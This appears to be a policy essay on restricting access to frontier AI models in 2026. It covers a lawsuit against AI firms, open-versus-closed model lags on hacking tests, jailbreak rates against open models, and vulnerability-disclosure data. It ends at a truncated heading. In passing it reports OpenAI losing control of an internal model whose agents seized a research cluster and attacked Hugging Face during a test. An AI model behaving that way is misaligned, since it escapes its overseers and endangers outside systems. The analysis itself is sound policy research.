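On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, and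 accuses the companies of following an "unlawful path to disaster".

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. A company can pursue both of these without releasing anything. The day after the groups filed the suit, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had responded.

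The plaintiffs are asking for much more than Amodei is. Unlike his plan, the lawsuit does not depend on the companies' cooperation or on a new law. But the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that existing law forbids what these companies do, and an order against five American companies would not stop Moonshot.

### Rivals, verification and testing

Few people in the industry believe that one company could usefully slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would gain if they stopped together. A law could solve this problem within the United States, but not between the United States and China.

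Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable software to steal. The strength of this argument depends on how much China relies on American work. The slowdown would also provide only limited time, as Lifland (2026) accepts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making superintelligence safe would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei refuses to risk such a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first.

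An agreement would also need verification. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June 2026 that this would be harder than in traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026). Inspectors can count missiles, but a company could use the same data centre to serve customers or to train its next model. Evaluators embedded in the company could tell which it was doing. It is unclear, though, whether China's government would let foreigners into its companies, or whether Washington would let Chinese inspectors into American ones.

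A less drastic alternative is to test models thoroughly before release without controlling development. In June 2026 Amodei compared this to the way aviation authorities certify aircraft. The comparison fails for models used only internally. OpenAI had no plans to release Internal Model 1, so a rule requiring tests before release would never have applied to it. Testing also set off the attack. A supporter of testing could answer that developers should test earlier and in better isolation, before their own staff put a model to wider use. That is a sensible improvement, but it would turn a rule about release into a rule about development. Amodei's own proposals moved in the same direction between June and September.

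### What follows for the three conditions

Limiting public access is not enough to ensure technical control of a model. OpenAI lost control of Internal Model 1 even though the public had no access to it.

Someone who wants to control development can also support access limits. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and then people with less money for security, or with worse intentions, could run similar agents.

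Controlling development would also change what developers need to disclose, because test results published when a model goes on sale would leave out models that are never sold. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wants companies to disclose more about frontier training and internal deployment because the public cannot make democratic decisions without that information. Citizens would also need a say earlier, since an assembly that decided which hospitals and banks could use a new model would have no influence over whether the company trained it or what the company's own agents did with it in the meantime.

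## How long access limits keep a capability out of general reach

A company, a regulator or a citizens' assembly can set rules for a restricted model, but the rules matter only until someone publishes another model that can do the same things. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many of its rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That November, five months after Mythos 5 came out, Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched it in a British government test.

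A capability usually spreads in steps. Another company may first sell it with weaker safeguards. Then someone publishes weights that only organisations with expensive hardware can run, and later a smaller model does the same work on a home computer. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the most advanced models within a year. Most estimates of the lag concern the middle step, measuring the time from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. They leave out the months before the closed model's release, when only its developer could use it.

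### The lag on hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. Its first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. They ranged from tasks suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to eight that call for at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro,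 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

The second test used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. A model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

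AISI has less confidence in the result from the ranges, because it has only a few of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Price did not limit the open models, since one attempt at a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model.

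The July estimate matched the open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 then beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), analysts say the gap could shrink to weeks.

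In hacking, K3 was much further behind. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

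The agencies also gave K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and asked it to write programs that exploit them. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to compare what the models can do, so an ordinary customer would get less help from the US models than these figures suggest.

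Three months later, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with far more computing power spent on the later stages of training. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new ranges with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts on one range and Mythos 5 finished two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and neither model finished the hardest range.

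Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro was four months behind it when Moonshot put it online and five when the weights came out. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same. The open models had therefore matched the spring's jumps about as quickly as they had matched earlier progress.

### Estimates for other skills

Several other organisations and researchers have measured the lag. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with older US models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies a version of that index to hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

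| Estimate | Skill | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | The best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Those tested by September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
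| Raschka | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from different definitions of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the closed model's lead could plausibly be due to chance. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

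The general lag does not seem to be shrinking steadily. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in early 2026. None of the estimates in the table covers biology, where the case for access limits depends most on how much time they gain. AISI also warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

### What the lag means in capability

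The lag in months is how long people must wait for a capability to reach open models. How much weaker those models are in the meantime also depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months makes the closed model 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the open one.

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. At that rate, if the best open model is four months behind the best closed one, the tasks it can complete are shorter by a factor of about 2.2. If it is seven months behind, the factor is about 3.8. When the best closed model can handle an eight-hour task, the best open one would therefore manage a task of between two and four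 hours.

This calculation mixes two skills, because METR's doubling time is mainly for software work and AISI's lag is for hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking, a doubling every 4.7 months, which gives factors of about 1.8 and 2.8. The true factors may be higher, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measured both quantities for hacking and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024 and a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, which puts the closed models ahead by a factor of two.

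The lag can also shorten while the gap in ability widens. A model six months behind trails by a factor of 1.7 if capability doubles every eight months, while a model four months behind trails by a factor of 2.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the lag was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now", and guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall.

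Attackers can make up for some of the lag by paying for more computing power. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also reports that when researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex more computing power for tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a larger factor than most of those above. People with a better model can buy more computing power too, so they stay ahead. But a well-funded criminal outside the vetted group may still be able to carry out a particular attack without waiting for the next open model.

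### Catching up, copying and stealing

Access rules do not stop a rival from training its own model. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all released open-weight models close enough to the frontier for government agencies to test them, so stopping any one company would not keep the others from catching up.

Vetting users does not seem to have slowed the arrival of comparable open models much. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to anyone, and an open model matched it on AISI's short tasks after four months. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5, and an open model matched it after four or five months. This is a single comparison across different tests, and rivals could also learn from Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public. Still, it suggests that most of the delay comes from keeping the weights private and from the difficulty of building a frontier model, and that trusted-access programmes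 add little.

Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has shown by how much. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, and Mowshowitz also judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled". But Fable 5 cannot explain most of K3's ability. It launched in June and was offline for nineteen days, so it had been available for less than a month in total when K3 appeared. Its answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training, though Moonshot may have learned from older models for longer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense if the closed models refused to answer questions about attacks, since Moonshot would then have had no such answers to train on. In that case, safeguards on closed models would also slow the spread of hacking ability, at least until developers like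 Moonshot trained for it directly.

Theft could eliminate the lag, and none of the estimates accounts for it because they compare only released models. Mythos is harder to steal than Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, because Anthropic's partners never hold the weights. Someone who steals a partner's login can use Mythos until Anthropic notices and closes the account, but cannot keep or publish a copy. The risk of a stolen login grows with the number of users, and about 200 organisations had access by June. To steal the weights, a thief would have to break into Anthropic or the data centres that run its models. OpenAI's agents took full control of one of its research clusters in July, so an attacker could also reach the computers inside an AI company.

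### Safeguards in open weights

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, but with the leading open models of 2026 they have hardly needed to. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests, and K3.1 Pro refused nothing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks at first, but AISI got round these refusals with little effort.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for Anthropic. They found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and so gains from this comparison, but the government tests found similar weaknesses in other Chinese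 models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but that it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often undo its refusal training easily, so strengthening that training would not keep a dangerous capability out of general reach. A safeguard that prevents the model from learning the capability is more likely to survive modification, because users then have nothing to unlock.

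In October 2026, Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model might have been even better at hacking without the cut, but it still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges. This is probably because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A developer that wants a model to excel at programming will find it hard to avoid making it good at hacking too.

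Knowledge of dangerous biology may be easier to leave out of a model, because a coding assistant does not need to know how to grow a virus. Users could still fine-tune the model on the missing material or give it the relevant documents. Removing the knowledge means an attacker needs more resources and expertise, which may be enough to stop amateurs but not a well-equipped laboratory. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, although several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

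### Export controls and bans on downloads

Some American officials have looked to trade law to keep capabilities from spreading. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work if they apply at the right chokepoints.

Controls on chips apply before anyone has trained a model. Since 2022 they have left Chinese laboratories short of computing power, which should slow their next models and might lengthen the lag before a capability is widely available. The controls may also encourage those laboratories to publish their weights. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a developer with few chips can publish its model and let foreign companies with plenty of chips run it for customers.

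Controls on foreign access to hosted models, such as the American directive of June 2026, can keep foreign attackers away from the strongest US systems and make distillation harder. They have no effect on a model that a Chinese company has trained and published.

A ban on downloading Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, because it would come after the weights were already public. The US government could order American websites to delete the files and forbid American companies to use them, but criminals could still get the weights from a foreign website or a file-sharing network. A ban could protect American companies from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but that would be a reason to control what hospitals and banks install.

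The computers that run the models are a better place to limit access. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to work at full capacity, so most attackers would have to rent it. Governments could require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers and watch for attacks. This would restore some control over the use of open models without banning them. It would work only in countries that enforced the rule, and would become less effective as smaller models caught up.

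### China's position

The Chinese government can most directly delay the point at which a restricted capability becomes widely available, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Webster is sure that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and concludes that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, gives the same explanation and expects that the authorities are following the risks closely and would act if they found a serious one.

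Open releases also benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world, attracting investors and talent to start-ups, and undercutting expensive American models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end these releases. Chinese internet platforms check users' identities and watch what they post, so a dissident with a powerful model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to change officials' minds.

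He was writing in August, when the best Chinese models were still well behind American ones at hacking. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November anyway. Beijing may have accepted the risk, or it may not have known how capable the model was, since AISI's results came out about a month later.

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of the lag if Chinese companies stopped releasing open models. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, while Ergo, an American model from Amazon, was 177 days behind. If Ergo were the best open model left, the general lag would almost double, to about six months. A decision in Beijing could add more delay than the trusted-access programmes appear to have done.

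### What the delay is worth

A head start of four to seven months is useful only if people can act in that time. In software they can repair flaws, and Glasswing's partners have shown that many flaws can be found in that time. But a repair protects people only after they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. In biology, where Amodei expects a defence to take years, a similar lag would be far too short to develop a vaccine, though it might give governments time to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

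The head start also recurs with each new capability. If closed models stay about five months ahead, defenders get about five months' notice of every new kind of attack. Access limits can therefore keep helping to control how AI is used, even though each capability eventually spreads.

Existing estimates compare open models with closed ones whether or not the developer restricted access, so they cannot show how much of the delay access limits cause. To measure this, evaluators would need to choose a dangerous ability in advance, such as finishing a well-defended range in half of all attempts, and test every new model for it on the same private tasks with the same budget. They would record when a developer first had the ability internally, when vetted users got it, when the public could buy it and when someone published weights that provided it. Comparing abilities that developers restricted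 with similar ones that they sold freely would show how many months the restrictions added. The evaluators would also need to know what share of vulnerable systems had been repaired by the time the open weights appeared. If restrictions added months and most of the repairs were finished by then, there would be strong evidence for access limits. If the open models arrived just as soon either way, or most systems were still unprotected, the case for putting resilience first would be much stronger.

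## Whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more

A head start of a few months is worth having only if a capability would otherwise help attackers more than defenders. The signatories of the July letter expect defenders to gain more from wide access, while Amodei thinks attackers may. A model's ability to find flaws in software doesn't show which side would gain more, because both sides can use the model and already have other tools.

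### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the thing to measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little. Their method, which they adapted from computer security, consists of six questions. One case they worked through was the use of open-weight models to find flaws in software:

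1. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? Anyone from a lone hacker to a government team might search software for a way in.
2. How great is the risk without open models? It was already considerable. An attacker needs only one flaw, whereas a defender has to deal with all of them, and automatic search tools have existed for years.
3. What defences exist? Organisations build several layers of protection, search their own code and pay outsiders who report flaws.
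4. What evidence shows that open models add risk? In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used one this way. They also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much, since its developer could hardly tell a criminal's search from a security tester's.
5. How easily can people defend against the added risk? Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
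6. What does the answer assume? It assumes that defenders will keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that stronger models will not upset the balance.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case but high for fake sexual images of real people. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and no developer can stop them.

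The conclusion about software is out of date. By November 2026 anyone with enough hardware could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 in British tests, so defenders could no longer count on having much better tools than attackers. Some open models can now write programs that exploit the flaws they find, a separate threat that needs its own analysis. The six questions are still useful, but somebody has to answer them again for each new generation of models.

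The answer also depends on what a model is compared with. K3.1 Pro adds a lot to what people could do with a search engine, but much less to what they could do with the open models of August. A series of releases can therefore add much risk even though each one adds little to the last. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

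### What early access to Mythos achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 vetted partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. While testing the restricted model, Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but the comparison is good evidence that the restricted model gave defenders a capability they could not have bought.

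Partners mostly repair their own products without announcing which model found the flaw. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's search of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
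| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account of the same programme. Its review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, against 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why VulnCheck's total is lower than Anthropic's 629. Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only the entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. Even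 on Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

That share will probably rise, because more than half of the reports seem to have gone out after early September and maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. VulnCheck stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 fixes that Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found on the dashboard in September.

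The shortage of people to check and repair flaws is a more lasting problem. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that reviewers checked about 6,000 candidate flaws in six months. At that pace, they would need more than two years to check the roughly 28,000 that nobody had reviewed or reported by November. Reviewers take the most serious ones first, which makes the delay less dangerous. Many confirmed flaws had also not yet been reported, although some turned out to be known already.

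Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out not to be useful. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. They had rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

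AI could speed up repairing flaws as well as finding them, but it is less reliable at repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write repairs for six complex flaws, using the versions open to approved security professionals. Few of either model's repairs were complete. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or changed how the program behaved. The sample was small and difficult, however, and companies have done better with ordinary flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used Opus 4.7, another model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

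Anthropic's explanation is that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes have to go through volunteers. If that is right, how quickly flaws are fixed depends more on who is responsible for the code than on whether access to the model is restricted.

### The surge in recorded flaws

A disclosed software flaw usually gets an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025 by a different count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. Only about 0.5% of the year's CVEs credit Anthropic, so most of the searching happened elsewhere, though some partners' finds will be credited to the partners themselves. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft, a Glasswing partner,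 averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June and published 1,415 in October.

VulnCheck has evidence that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026. The share was the same in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026).

A steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If it counted them the same way both times, the monthly number has more than doubled since June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's narrower count is also rising. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) lists 141 exploited flaws for January to August, compared with 127 for all of 2025. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports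 that the US cybersecurity agency added 37% more flaws to its list of exploited ones than a year before, while recorded flaws rose 105%.

Comparing the number of exploited software flaws with the number of recorded flaws can mislead. More organisations can now issue CVEs, the identifiers given to publicly known flaws. This increases the number of recorded flaws and makes the exploited share look smaller, even if attackers are just as active. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both totals, does not divide one by the other.

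Attackers seem to be getting faster once a flaw is public. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. Google's researchers also think that attackers are mainly turning known flaws into working attacks quickly, possibly by using AI to compare software before and after a repair. If so, every published fix helps attackers against people who haven't installed it. Many organisations are slow to install fixes. According to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, a 2026 Verizon report found that the median time to patch had risen from 32 days the year before, and that exploited flaws were the most common way into a system, accounting for 31% of data breaches.

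These figures cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. They cover only the attacks that someone noticed, and a flaw that attackers used once counts as much as one they used against a thousand hospitals. Nobody can count the attacks that repairs prevented. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. VulnCheck thinks this suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but maintainers may also have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher judged in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But he was describing a time when companies still restricted the models that were best at hacking. Almost all of these figures date from before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

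### Attacks with closed and open models

Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, reports that most known attacks involving AI in the first half of 2026 used it to improve familiar methods, and that few came close to full autonomy. The July attack on Hugging Face was far more autonomous, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, so it is evidence about technical control and doesn't show what criminals would do with wider access.

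The clearest record of misuse of open-weight models concerns images. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents of people using them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Hacking with open models is harder to trace because their developers have no logs to search for attacks. Published cases therefore tend to make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are.

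Experts also disagreed about how much risk a closed model added. After a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

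Stamos's argument was about marginal risk compared with other public models. It applies to what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, which may have been much less than the underlying model could do. In July, British and American testers switched off the outer safeguards of the strongest US models and found them far better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, the best open model at the time. So Stamos could be right about Fable as Anthropic sold it, but the same model could still have added a serious risk without its safeguards.

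### Biology

There is much less evidence about biological weapons, and nobody can wait for attacks to provide more. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with using only the internet. Both studies are almost three years old and tested even older models, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

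They also measured access to information, which may not be the main obstacle for attackers. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs practical know-how that people rarely write down. A beginner could get a perfect explanation of a laboratory technique from a model and still be unable to carry it out. But a model that can suggest what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment might replace some of that know-how.

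A study of marginal risk today would have to test practical skill. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to work with a model or with the internet alone, and give both groups harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those an attacker would need. The model should run without safeguards, since people who download an open model can remove them. If the group with the model wrote better plans but did no better on the laboratory tasks, the result would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. If that group also completed more of the tasks, the case for limiting access would be stronger. Even then, averages could hide the most important result, because a model that does little for most beginners might still help a few talented ones a great deal.

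Tests of a model by itself are easier to run, but they don't show whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more. For example, Mythos 5 showed scientific ability when it predicted how genetic changes affect a virus's shell, but that test didn't show what a beginner could do with the model.

Amodei's argument in Anthropic's July statement depends less on how many people could carry out an attack than on how many years a defence would take. Software can be defended much faster. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and they can send the same fix to every user at once. A vaccine, even one that AI designed in an afternoon, would still have to go through trials and manufacture before reaching people one at a time.

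If Amodei is right, the usual defence of open models fails in biology, because defenders would be slower than attackers even with the same model. His argument assumes that a model could get an attacker past the practical obstacles, which no evidence described here has shown. Kapoor and Narayanan's remedies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, so governments can adopt them before anyone settles the dispute.

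### Defenders first or everyone at once

Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent for giving everyone access. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, and they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes can be painful, as when 15-year-olds took down large shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet.

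A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but turning the crash into an attack still takes skill. The best models can now do both, so releasing them freely helps unskilled attackers more than fuzzers did. Defenders still have to confirm the flaw, fix it and persuade people to install the fix.

Early access helps defenders with these slower steps. If someone confirms a flaw promptly, maintainers need about two weeks to fix it and a typical organisation needs a little over a month to install the fix, so all of this fits easily into a lead of four to seven months over open models. But that lead is too short to clear the backlog of unreviewed flaws. The benefit of early access therefore depends on how many people are available to check and repair code, and admitting a few hundred more organisations would achieve little if they had nobody to do this work.

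Early access also leaves out defenders whom the developer does not know. People outside Anthropic's own search found most of the flaws recorded in 2026, and many of them presumably used models that anyone could buy. A rule that kept all capable models from the public would have stopped much of that work.

The release of K3.1 Pro's weights in November makes it possible to compare early access for defenders with wide access in cybersecurity. Early access would look wise if attacks increased sharply over the following months and mainly hit software that nobody had searched with Mythos, especially if attackers exploited fewer flaws in Firefox and other partner products than in similar software. The case for wide access would be stronger if attacks hardly increased and small firms and volunteers used the free model to repair systems that Glasswing never reached. If attackers kept using mostly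 old flaws with available fixes, installing those fixes faster would do more good than either policy.

In biology, waiting to see whether a release helps attackers more than defenders would mean waiting for an outbreak, so the evidence has to come from controlled studies before release. If those studies find that a model gives beginners substantial practical help, a few months' head start for vaccine developers would not be enough to make a general release safe.

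## Who gained power when access was restricted in 2026

Early access can give defenders a head start, but someone has to decide who counts as a defender. Until June 2026, American AI companies decided this for their own models. By mid-July, according to press reports, the White House was deciding it for them, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. The United States is therefore the best available test of whether access limits concentrate power.

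### The order of 2 June

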